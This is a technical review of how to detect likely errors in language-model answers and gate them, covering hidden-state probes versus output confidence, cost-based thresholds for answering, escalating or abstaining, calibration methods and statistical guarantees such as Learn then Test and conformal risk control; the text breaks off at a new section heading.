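Output confidence is least useful for detecting errors when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Semantic entropy is then zero, as it is when the model is reliably right. Phillips and colleagues saw this with Qwen3 4B on trivia. Many of its answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy at or near zero, so no threshold on that score could separate them. A probe gave these answers a wide range of error scores, and the wrong ones often scored higher.

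Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how much a probe helps with such errors. Three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answered about 6,100 FinQA questions, which financial analysts wrote about company filings. Each question requires finding a few figures and calculating something from them. For each question in a large subset, Wang sampled eight more answers and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Depending on the model, 15% to 23% of confident answers were wrong.

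Unlike token probability, a probe is trained on graded answers, so it could score higher just because of that training. Wang therefore also trained a classifier on the same labels to combine P(True) with three measures of token probability. The table gives the AUROC of this classifier and of a linear probe on the hidden states averaged over the answer.

| Model | All answers: output signals | All answers: probe | Confident: output signals | Confident: probe | Unsure: output signals | Unsure: probe |
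|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.705 | 0.786 | 0.646 | 0.766 | 0.655 | 0.722 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.540 | 0.701 | 0.711 | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.724 | 0.776 | 0.646 | 0.755 | 0.692 | 0.715 |

The probe's lead is 0.11 to 0.16 on confident answers and 0.02 to 0.07 on the rest. Part of this difference comes from how Wang chose the groups, because selecting answers that the model gives consistently leaves less variation in any output signal that tracks consistency. But an operator using output confidence would miss the errors on confident answers. A probe that used only the question scored 0.70 to 0.73 on confident answers, so most of the advantage was available before the model generated any output.

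The probe helped most when the model read the right figures but calculated wrongly, or gave a result with the wrong sign. On these two kinds of confident error, the probe scored 0.70 to 0.81, while the output signals scored 0.47 to 0.61. The gap was smaller when the model had picked the wrong figure from the filing.

There are several reasons for caution about these results:

- On TAT-QA, a second financial dataset with simpler questions, the probe and the combined output signals did about equally well overall. The confident groups there contained only 44 to 74 wrong answers, too few to establish a lead over the output signals.
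- A probe on a copy of Qwen3 8B with random weights scored 0.625 in a pilot test, because even a random network passes on some features of the text. The probe's scores should therefore be compared with about 0.63, not 0.5.
- Over all FinQA answers, agreement among the eight samples beat the probe for Llama, by 0.82 to 0.76. Llama changed its answer far more often than the other two models, so agreement was more informative.

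Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the better signal depends on which errors the gate has to tell apart. Three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters gave one main answer and five sampled answers to each of 4,000 factual questions. A probe used the hidden state at the end of the question to predict whether any of the six answers would be right. They compared the probe with the entropy of the first answer token.

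Entropy was better than the probe at distinguishing errors that the model kept repeating from errors that varied between samples, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87 compared with 0.59 to 0.71. This is unsurprising, since entropy measures how settled the model's choice is. In two of the three models, the probe was better at identifying errors where at least one sample was right, by 0.13 and 0.17 AUROC. However, the probe's AUROC was still only 0.61 to 0.64, and each model made just 33 to 71 such errors.

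Over all questions, the probe led by 0.15 in Llama and 0.11 in Gemma and tied with entropy in Qwen. These figures are little evidence of how well the probe would work as a gate, because the models declined to answer most of the questions. Abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the cases where the model gave no right answer, so the probe was largely predicting when the model would abstain.

Probes can also miss errors from which a model is unlikely to recover. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 8B reason through hard maths problems, then restarted the reasoning from many intermediate points to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. A probe that flagged answers with an estimated chance of error above 50% missed 47% of the wrong answers whose reasoning had stayed recoverable throughout,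 and 81% of those in which a single step had made recovery very unlikely. A second probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, tended to give higher error scores to the cases where recovery was very unlikely. The weakness therefore seems to depend on how the probe is trained.

### Classifiers that read the text

The information ceiling suggests that a good text classifier could compete with a probe, but Wang did not test one. Subhnil and colleagues built one from eleven features of the model's reasoning, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and the number and length of sentences. Their classifier, made of many small decision trees, predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.78 for Qwen3 4B and 0.77 for Qwen3 8B. The probe reached 0.81 for both.

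The researchers decided before the test that a probe would have to beat the text classifier by at least 0.05 to show that it was using information in the hidden states. The probe's lead was statistically distinguishable from zero but smaller than that. Eleven simple features of the text were therefore enough to get most of the probe's improvement over guessing. A customer without access to activations could compute these features if the model's full reasoning is visible. Logistic regression on the same features did worse than the decision trees, so a weak text classifier can make a probe look better than it is.

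The question alone can help predict whether a model's sampled answers will disagree. Ghosh and colleagues compared probes trained to make this prediction with a classifier that used only weighted word counts. At the earliest layer where the probe became useful, the word counts did better in nine of eleven combinations of model and factual dataset. At its best layer, the probe led in all eleven, by about 0.07 on average, and in all thirteen combinations involving maths, by about 0.15. These leads are somewhat inflated because the best of 21 depths was chosen on the same small sample. The labels also record disagreement between sampled answers, so the test doesn't directly measure how well the probe predicts confident errors.

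To predict whether Llama 3.2 3B would refuse a request, Gao used a text classifier that combined features of the wording with three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model given the same prompt. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.899, while a probe on the 3B model's own hidden states reached 0.934 and took much less compute. This advantage may not carry over to predicting wrong answers, because refusals depend on the 3B model in particular, whereas a larger model's broader factual knowledge is enough to assess many answers.

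### When combining signals helps

A gate can use more than one signal. Phillips and colleagues trained a logistic regression on two numbers, a measure of output uncertainty and the score of a probe that reads the question. On trivia, neither signal was best for every model:

| Model | Probe (AUROC) | Semantic entropy (AUROC) | Probe's lead | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.888 | 0.844 | +0.044 | 0.54 |
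| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.884 | −0.071 | 0.51 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.750 | 0.823 | −0.073 | 0.50 |

The correlations matter because a second signal helps only to the extent that it differs from the first. Suppose, under the same bell-curve assumption as before, that each signal on its own separates the curves for right and wrong answers by d standard deviations, and that the signals have a correlation of ρ among right answers and also among wrong ones. The best weighted sum of the two then separates the curves by

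d × √(2 / (1 + ρ)).

Two signals with an AUROC of 0.75 each would reach 0.83 when combined if they were independent, 0.78 if their correlation were 0.5, and 0.76 if it were 0.9.

Averaged over the four models, the combined score had a higher AUROC than output uncertainty alone on all three datasets that Phillips and colleagues tested. It also usually brought the error rate among released answers closer to the target. The clearest exception was on MedicalQA, the hardest dataset, where adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably do this. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a probe is harder to calibrate when the model is often wrong. They fitted the combination on the same data as the probe, which makes the results slightly optimistic.

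Other results fit this pattern. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, the probe and first-token entropy were equally good for Qwen over all questions, and combining them gave an AUROC 0.07 higher than entropy alone. But entropy was better than the probe at telling repeated errors from varying ones, and adding the probe there changed the AUROC by −0.03 to +0.02. Wang found that adding the output signals to the probe raised its AUROC on FinQA from 0.764 to 0.792 for Llama, but only from 0.786 to 0.794 for Qwen. On the smaller TAT-QA dataset, adding them lowered the AUROC for Gemma from 0.733 to 0.714.

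The compute a combination needs depends mostly on its output signal. Adding token probability to a probe takes almost no extra compute. Adding semantic entropy with ten samples per question would require the insurer to generate another 100,000 answers a day. Phillips and colleagues also tested a substitute that takes less compute, a second probe that estimates semantic entropy from the question and needs sampled answers only during training.

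## Choosing a threshold from the costs of each outcome

One way to set a gate's threshold is to assign a cost to each outcome and have the system take the action with the lowest expected cost.

### The cost of answering, abstaining and escalating

Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, and assume for now that the predictor estimates it accurately. Let L be the cost of releasing a wrong answer, A the cost of abstaining, and R the cost of a review by a person. Reviewers also make mistakes, so let h be the share of cases they get wrong. If right answers cost nothing and a reviewer's mistake costs as much as the model's, the expected costs are:

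- Answer: pL
- Abstain: A
- Escalate: R + hL

Suppose a wrong answer costs the insurer $100, abstaining costs $12 because some customers give up, and a review costs $4 in staff time. If reviewers get 5% of cases wrong, escalating costs $9 on average. The system should then answer when p is below 9% and escalate otherwise. It should never abstain, because that costs $3 more than escalating. If reviewers got 10% of cases wrong, escalating would cost $14, so the system should abstain whenever p is above 12% and never escalate.

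With constant costs, the gate never needs both abstention and escalation. Abstaining costs A and escalating costs R + hL, and neither depends on p, so the same option has the lower cost for every question. The gate therefore needs only one threshold, min(A, R + hL) / L, as in Chow's 1970 rule for rejecting inputs. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) notes that if consulting the expert has a constant cost, learning when to defer becomes the older problem of learning when to reject. All of this assumes that reviewers have time for every case they receive.

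### When reviewers find the same cases hard

Reviewers probably do worse on the cases that the model finds hard. Suppose they get 2% of cases wrong when the model was right, and 22% when the model was wrong. Their overall error rate on cases with a given p is then

h = 0.02(1 − p) + 0.22p = 0.02 + 0.2p.

More generally, h = h₀ + h₁p, where h₀ is the reviewers' error rate on cases the model gets right and h₁ is how much higher it is on cases the model gets wrong. For the insurer, escalating now costs 4 + 100(0.02 + 0.2p) = 6 + 20p dollars, so all three actions have a place:

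| Chance of error | Answer | Escalate | Abstain | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $7 | $12 | Answer |
| 20% | $20 | $10 | $12 | Escalate |
| 50% | $50 | $16 | $12 | Abstain |

Answering and escalating cost the same when 100p = 6 + 20p, which gives p = 0.075. Escalating and abstaining cost the same when 6 + 20p = 12, which gives p = 0.30. The system should answer below 7.5%, escalate from there up to 30%, and abstain above that. In general, the two thresholds are

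t₁ = (R + h₀L) / ((1 − h₁)L) and t₂ = (A − R − h₀L) / (h₁L).

If the chance of error without review is 7.5%, reviewers get 3.5% of cases wrong, so a review lowers the chance of error by 4 percentage points. That saves $4 on average, which equals the cost of the review. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives the same condition for handing a case to a second classifier, which is worthwhile when the expected reduction in error exceeds the cost of using that classifier.

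Escalation is useful only if t₁ is below t₂, which depends heavily on h₁. If reviewers got 50% of the model's errors wrong instead of 22%, escalating would be the best option only between about 11.5% and 12.5%. Such a high error rate may be realistic. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) gave experts questions about non-disclosure agreements that a model had answered wrongly. The experts' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 34.2%. However, some of the reference labels for these questions may be wrong, so the score may understate how well the experts did.

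Higher stakes can also make escalation less attractive. If a wrong answer cost the insurer $200 and the other costs stayed the same, the system should answer when the predicted chance of error is below 5%, escalate from 5% to 10%, and abstain above 10%. This is because reviewers' mistakes would cost more, while abstaining would still cost $12. In practice, abstaining may also cost more when a question matters more.

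Some wrong answers are much more harmful than others, so the rule can use a different L for each kind. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. The paper uses illustrative costs of 100 for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. If reviewers are perfect, the system should escalate a prediction of safe water when its chance of error exceeds 1%, but a prediction of warm water only when that chance exceeds 33%. The insurer could likewise set a lower threshold for answers about claims deadlines than for answers about office hours.

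A cost threshold limits the chance of error in each released answer, while selective risk is the average over all released answers. If the insurer releases only answers with a chance of error below 7.5%, its selective risk will be below 7.5%, perhaps far below. If it instead aimed for a selective risk of 7.5%, it would release some answers whose expected cost from errors is higher than the cost of a review.

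### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule requires calibrated probabilities, but a probe's raw scores are often poorly calibrated. The usual fix is to fit a correction on labelled answers that were not used to train the probe.

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with two parameters. If q is the raw score, the corrected probability is

p = σ(a · log(q / (1 − q)) + b),

where a and b minimise cross-entropy on the labelled answers. Changing b shifts all the scores up or down, and changing a spreads them out or pulls them together. *MARS* (2026), a method for deciding when to stop parallel reasoning runs, uses Platt scaling partly because L2 regularisation pulls a logistic model's scores towards 0.5. It fits the correction on the model's own training data, which is less risky for its six-parameter model than it would be for a probe with thousands of weights.

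Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of error never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled answers by score and merges neighbouring groups whose error rates are out of order. For example, if four groups of equal size have error rates of 2%, 6%, 4% and 15%, it merges the middle two into one group at 5%. Each new answer gets the error rate of the group its score falls in. Answers in the same group become tied, so the ranking gets slightly coarser, whereas Platt scaling leaves the ranking unchanged as long as a is positive.

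Platt scaling should need fewer labels than isotonic regression because it has only two parameters, but it can stay miscalibrated even with unlimited data if the real error rates don't follow a logistic curve. The choice between them often matters little in practice. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression changed expected calibration error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

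Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trained a linear probe on Gemma 2 2B's answers, about 98% of which were to reading-comprehension questions. The probe's AUROC was 0.88, but its expected calibration error was 0.22, partly because the training gave right answers less weight. Correcting the scores with Platt scaling reduced this error to 0.006.

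When Alves and Vermeersch instead prompted the model to score its own answers, the scores had a calibration error of only 0.07 before any correction. But their AUROC was 0.57, and they took eight distinct values across 10,705 answers. A threshold on the probe's scores could release 62% of answers at 95% accuracy, while no threshold on the model's own scores reached that accuracy.

A few hundred labels may be enough to usefully correct a model's confidence score. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, put a threshold on P(True), the model's rating of its own answer, and tested it with OLMo 3 7B on short factual questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 3, and an abstention earned 0, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of error was below 25%. The average score was −0.887 with raw P(True), −0.042 after correction with 100 labelled questions, +0.023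 with 200, and +0.036 with all 2,540. With 100 labels, abstaining on every question would still have scored better.

### Measuring calibration error

A correction should be tested on answers that were not used to fit it. For example, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) fits both kinds of correction on half of its held-out medical questions and measures calibration error on the other half.

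Expected calibration error, the usual measure, can change abruptly when the scores barely change. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, give an example that also applies to the insurer. If every answer gets a score of 10% and 10% are wrong, the error is 0. If the wrong answers instead get 9.9% and the right ones 10.1%, grouping answers by their exact scores gives an error of 0.18, because every answer at 9.9% is wrong and none at 10.1% is. Putting both scores in the same bin gives an error of almost 0. The result therefore depends on the bins, and Rossellini and colleagues prove that no method can estimate the exact quantity reliably for every kind of score and data.

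They propose a measure called cutoff calibration error, which is better suited to gates. For any range of scores, take the number of errors that the scores predict, subtract the actual number, and divide the difference by the total number of answers. The cutoff calibration error is the size of the largest such gap over all ranges. In symbols, with yᵢ equal to 1 for a wrong answer and p̂ᵢ its score,

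C = max over ranges I of | (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − p̂ᵢ) · 1[p̂ᵢ in I] |.

Suppose the insurer's 10,000 scores predict 150 errors among the released answers, but 250 of those answers are wrong. Then C is at least (250 − 150) / 10,000, or 0.01.

This measure gives an upper limit on how much money miscalibration can waste. For a gate that either answers or abstains, Rossellini and colleagues prove a bound that works out to at most 2CL in extra cost per question, compared with the best correction that never reverses the ranking. With C = 0.01 and L = $100, that is at most $2. They also prove that isotonic regression makes C small given enough data, whatever the data look like. However, this guarantee is very loose, and using it to be 95% sure that C is below 0.05 would take about 500,000 labelled answers.

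Calibration matters most near the thresholds. If the insurer's predictor estimates a 40% chance of error for answers that are wrong 50% of the time, the system abstains at either probability, so the miscalibration does no harm. For this reason, *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) argues that expected calibration error can greatly overstate the loss from miscalibration, and instead measures the largest loss that miscalibration could cause in any decision.

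### How miscalibration moves the threshold

A miscalibrated score makes the gate act as if it had a different threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove this for a constant bias in *Act or Escalate?* If the insurer's predictor understates every chance of error by 5 percentage points, the system will keep answering until the real chance of error reaches 12.5%, instead of 7.5%. At 12.5%, answering costs $12.50, while escalating would cost $8.50. A small bias does less harm, because the two actions cost nearly the same close to the threshold.

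Training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers causes a much larger bias. For the insurer, it would inflate the odds of an error about ninefold, so a score of 7.5% would correspond to a real chance of error of about 0.9%, and a score of 30% to about 4.5%. If the insurer applied thresholds of 7.5% and 30% to the raw scores, the system would escalate answers that are 99% likely to be right and abstain, at a cost of $12, on answers it could release at an expected cost of $5.

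Low thresholds are hard to set accurately because they depend on rare errors. In Yu and colleagues' river study, a predictor that combined six kinds of signal ranked errors better than the classifier's own confidence, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But it led to higher costs, 0.567 per day against 0.416, because it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. Using the combined predictor required estimating whether the chance of error was above 1%, and its 1,195 training cases contained only about 100 errors. The study used a small weather-based classifier and simulated reviewers, but the same difficulty would apply to a language-model gate with a low threshold.

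### Leaving the decision to the model

An operator could avoid this work by prompting the model to escalate or abstain when it is unsure. The main difficulty is that the threshold then depends on the model, often in ways the operator can't predict.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on tasks such as predicting whether a lender approved a loan. The prompt included a statistic indicating how accurate the prediction was likely to be, such as the lender's 91% approval rate for applicants with credit scores above 700. The model made its prediction and then either acted on it or escalated. Each model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it escalated half the time, estimated by fitting a line to its escalation rates.

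GPT-5-mini had an implicit threshold of 53% and GPT-5-nano had one of 91%. Qwen3.5 9B's was 56% and Qwen3.5 397B's was 81%. The larger model escalated more readily in the Qwen family and less readily in the GPT-5 family, so size doesn't predict the threshold. These prompts gave no costs, so none of the thresholds was wrong. But an operator who replaced one model with another from the same family could greatly change how many cases reach reviewers.

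The researchers then told the models that acting on a wrong prediction was four times as bad as escalating, which makes escalation the right choice when accuracy is below 75%. The table shows how often two models chose correctly.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
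| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs did little for Qwen unless it also reasoned before deciding, whereas GPT-5-mini improved even with minimal reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen on worked examples of the cost calculation was more effective. It then made the right choice 98% to 100% of the time on all four datasets, including one it was not trained on.

However, fine-tuning mainly taught the model to do the arithmetic. When the prompt left out the accuracy statistic, the fine-tuned model generated one, usually between 75% and 85%, and only about 84% of its choices were right. At the four-to-one cost ratio, only 48% to 68% were right. An external gate can do the same arithmetic with one or two comparisons, but it needs an error predictor for the harder task of estimating the chance of error.

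Other experiments suggest that models respond weakly to stated costs. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one, and abstention rates hardly changed. The study then used an external rule to decide when to abstain, applying the best threshold for each penalty to the model's stated confidence. On a very hard exam, with penalties of at least 10 times the reward, this rule improved the average score of all ten models, but they still scored below the zero they would have earned by always abstaining. The stated confidences had calibration errors of 0.47 to 0.85, so the threshold that would be best for calibrated confidence was not the best one for these models.

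Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated a threshold, the minimum probability of being right at which an answer was worth giving. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is following the threshold.

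The share of questions answered did change with an external threshold on corrected P(True), falling from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 4% at 90%. At 50%, this method clearly scored better than the prompt that offered "I abstain", but at 75% the difference was too small to be sure of. These results used labels from the test questions, and the advantage could disappear when the labels came from a different dataset.

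Abstention is still related to the model's internal confidence. Gemma 3 27B abstained less often when Kumaran and colleagues added a direction associated with high confidence to its hidden states, and more often when they added the opposite direction. The larger models they tested also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not at the rate the threshold called for. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when instructed to abstain only if its confidence was below 10%.

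### Answering despite an internal signal

A model can also answer a question even when its activations indicate that the question is unanswerable. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions that had no definite answer or lacked essential information. Just before each response, they compared the scores of two tokens: the most likely one to begin an answer and the most likely one to begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". The difference between these scores distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. However, the answer token still scored higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

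The researchers traced this difference to about 5% of each model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the two kinds of component that make up its layers. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to outweigh them.

A small classifier using these components' contributions decided correctly 81% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference. It also reduced abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to 13%. Part of this gain may come from a better threshold, since the researchers tuned the classifier's threshold on labelled data but left the model's at zero. But the classifier also ranked questions better, by about 0.08 AUROC. It detects only unanswerable questions, so a gate would still need an error predictor for wrong answers to answerable ones.

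## Thresholds with statistical guarantees

An operator who can't quantify the harm of errors may prefer to set a target, such as a selective risk of at most 5%. The simplest method is to choose the most lenient threshold that meets the target on the calibration set. The error rate in use can easily exceed the target, because the calibration set is a finite sample.

Suppose the insurer grades 400 answers, and at some threshold the gate releases 300 of them. If the true selective risk at that threshold is 6%, the observed error rate among those 300 will still be 5% or less about 28% of the time. The problem gets worse when an operator tries many thresholds and keeps the most lenient one that passes, because this tends to select a threshold where the sample happened to contain few errors.

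### Testing a single threshold

If the insurer fixes the threshold in advance, it can work out how few errors would be convincing. Suppose the true selective risk is exactly 5%. The number of errors among 300 independent answers then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of seeing k or fewer is

p = Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(300, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(300 − j),

where C(300, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of 300. This chance is 3.4% for k = 8 and 6.5% for k = 9. If the true risk were higher than 5%, such low counts would be even rarer.

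The insurer can therefore certify the threshold only when p is at most 5%. Under this rule, a threshold whose selective risk exceeds 5% will pass at most one time in 20, which is what 95% confidence means here. The threshold passes with eight errors but not with nine, even though nine errors are only 3% of 300. The same calculation can produce an upper limit on the selective risk, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is about 4.8% after eight errors and 5.2% after nine.

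### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, extended this kind of test to a choice among many thresholds. For an error gate, the procedure is:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration set.
2. At each threshold, count the released answers and the errors among them, and compute p.
3. Decide which thresholds pass, correcting for the number tried.
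4. Use the most lenient threshold that passes. If none passes, abstain on every question.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% chance of a mistake equally among the thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each needs a p of at most 0.25%, so 300 released answers can contain at most five errors. With 100 thresholds, the limit is three errors.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this penalty. The operator tests the thresholds in order, usually from strictest to most lenient, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5%. The procedure can certify a threshold that misses the target only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The limit therefore stays at eight errors in 300.

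The drawback is that a very strict threshold may release too few answers to pass. With a 5% target, a threshold that releases only 40 answers can't pass even if all of them are right, so a sequence that starts with that threshold ends immediately. The operator has to choose a less strict starting threshold without looking at the grades.

Learn then Test guarantees that, with 95% probability over the draw of the calibration set, the selective risk at the chosen threshold is at most 5%. The proof uses independence in step 2, because the binomial formula assumes that each released answer is a separate draw with the same chance of error. The proof also assumes that the error predictor is fixed, so the calibration set can't include answers used to train the probe or correct its scores.

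The binomial formula works only when each answer is either right or wrong. If the grader gives partial credit, a more general bound is needed, and it can be much looser. The simplest one, Hoeffding's inequality, adds about 7 percentage points to the observed error rate with 300 answers, so it could not certify a 5% target even if the sample contained no errors.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee but doesn't require independence. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Conformal Risk Control*. For a gate, each question has a loss of 1 if the system releases a wrong answer to it, and 0 otherwise. The operator chooses the most lenient threshold at which

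(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration questions, k is the number of wrong answers released among them, and α is the target. With 400 questions and a 5% target, k can be as high as 19.

The proof assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new question could therefore just as well have been any of the calibration questions. Independent draws from one source satisfy this assumption, but it does not require independence.

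The proof compares the real threshold with the one the insurer could pick if it already knew whether the answer to the new question was wrong. That imagined threshold is the most lenient one at which at most a share α of all n + 1 questions receive a wrong answer. The real rule adds 1 to the error count, as if the new answer were wrong, so its threshold is at least as strict. A stricter threshold never releases more wrong answers, so the new question's loss can't be higher under the real rule. The imagined threshold doesn't depend on the order of the n + 1 questions, and because the questions are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss at that threshold is the average over all of them, which is at most α.

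*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that this expectation covers the calibration data as well as the new question. The error rate meets the target on average over many calibration sets, but it may be too high for the one the operator has. In one of the original experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to calibrate an image model to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

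The method also limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not of released answers. If the insurer releases 300 of its 400 calibration answers and 19 of those 300 are wrong, the wrong answers make up 4.75% of all questions, which satisfies the rule, but 6.3% of released answers.

An extreme example shows why it matters whether a guarantee needs independence. Suppose that on one day in ten, the insurer's policy database fails to load and every answer is wrong. The insurer collects its whole calibration set on a single day. Those questions are exchangeable with a new question from the same day, so conformal risk control's guarantee holds: the gate releases everything on a good day and no more than about 5% of the answers on a bad one. With Learn then Test, however, the insurer would see no errors in its sample nine times out of ten, and would conclude with 95% confidence that the long-run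 error rate is below 5%, when it is 10%. Gao makes the general point that exchangeability without independence is not enough for this kind of high-confidence statement.

The term "conformal risk control" can mislead. Salem and colleagues, and Kotte (2026) in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, use it for procedures that limit selective risk at a stated confidence level, which makes them closer to Learn then Test.

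### Average guarantees for released answers

Several recent papers try to extend conformal risk control's average guarantee to selective risk. They first change the loss so that, with a 5% target, a released wrong answer counts as +0.95, a released right answer as −0.05, and a flagged answer as 0. Selective risk is then at most 5% exactly when the expected loss is at most 0.

This loss is not monotone, because a stricter threshold removes some wrong answers, which lowers the loss, and some right answers, which raises it. The proof above assumes that a stricter threshold never raises the loss, so it does not apply here. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this assumption, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

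Their general remedy is to replace each example's loss with the highest value it takes at the current threshold or any stricter one. For selective risk, this makes the rule abstain on every question. A strict enough threshold flags every answer, so a right answer's loss becomes 0 instead of −0.05, and the total can never fall below zero.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying the same operation to the average loss over the calibration set. The second method is less strict, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of a very large calibration set. Lin and Dong (2026) used it in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*. With a 15% target and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, average error rates were 14.3% on conversational questions and 13.8% on medical ones. The gate released 46% and 59% of the answers, about 6 and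 7 percentage points more than a method based on Hoeffding's inequality.

In *LEC*, Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler rule with a finite-sample guarantee. The rule picks the most lenient threshold at which the total loss on the calibration set is at most −1. For 300 released answers and a 5% target, this allows at most 14 errors. The paper's proof assumes only exchangeability.

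The guarantee turned out to be false. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the LEC paper, gives a counterexample with 25 independent calibration answers and a 20% target. The error rate in this case, calculated exactly, is 20.8%. The excess is small, but it shows that passing the test on the calibration set does not ensure that the error rate meets the target on average.

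The table compares the rules for the insurer's 400 calibration questions, of which the gate releases 300, with a 5% target.

| Rule | Most errors allowed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate | 15 | None |
| LEC | 14 | None, because of the counterexample |
| Conformal risk control | 19 | On average, at most 5% of all questions get a wrong answer |
| Learn then Test, fixed sequence | 8 | With 95% confidence, at most 5% of released answers are wrong |
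| Learn then Test, Bonferroni with 20 thresholds | 5 | With 95% confidence, at most 5% of released answers are wrong |

One way to repair the average guarantee is to measure how stable the threshold is. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bounds the extra risk by how much the result changes when one calibration example is left out. Wang, Ye and colleagues built on this idea with a method that first uses separate data to certify a safe threshold, with an expected loss well below zero. It then uses the calibration set to relax that threshold, allowing at most a fixed number of extra answers. In the better of the method's two versions, this number is small enough that the safety margin would cover the expected harm even if every extra answer were wrong.

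This raised the coverage of Qwen2.5 32B from 67% to 78% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, with a 20% target. However, Learn then Test released more answers in 51 of 60 comparisons, and its guarantee applies to the particular threshold the operator uses. Learn then Test still seems the better choice for a gate whose answers are either right or wrong.

### The share of questions a gate must refuse

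Some targets are out of reach without many abstentions, however good the error predictor is. Let m be the model's error rate on all questions, a the target for released answers, and c the coverage. Wrong answers among those released make up at most a·c of all questions, and wrong answers among those refused make up at most 1 − c. Together they have to account for every error, so

m ≤ a·c + (1 − c), which gives 1 − c ≥ (m − a) / (1 − a).

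Kotte calculates this minimum for a 72-billion-parameter model that extracts names from news articles. The model's error rate, counting partial errors, is 24%, so it must abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs (0.14 / 0.90) to meet a 10% target. For a 3-billion-parameter model with a 42% error rate, the minimum is 35.6%.

A gate can achieve the minimum abstention rate only if every answer it withholds is completely wrong. The insurer's assistant is wrong 10% of the time, so a 1% error target would require abstaining on at least 9.1% of questions. By the earlier estimate, its actual gate would have to flag about 43%. The formula is therefore most useful for ruling out a target before anyone collects calibration data.

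Kotte also tested how often certification succeeds in practice, using six open-weight models, eight datasets, six scores based on the models' outputs, and targets of up to 20%. Of 716 combinations, the best of three bounds certified 80, and all 80 met the target on test data. In 72 of the 80, the loss varied little between examples. This happens, for example, when a model extracts fields from text into a structured format, a task where the average error rate was only 3%. On one set of trivia questions, where models were wrong 80% of the time, no combination was certified even at a 20% target.

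These counts may be somewhat pessimistic. Kotte started with the strictest threshold that would release at least 20 answers, then tested more lenient ones until one failed. With a 10% target and Kotte's 90% confidence level, a threshold must release at least 150 answers to pass the Hoeffding version of the test, even if none is wrong. Some sequences may therefore have failed at the first step even though a more lenient threshold would have passed.

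### Certifying a false-alarm rate

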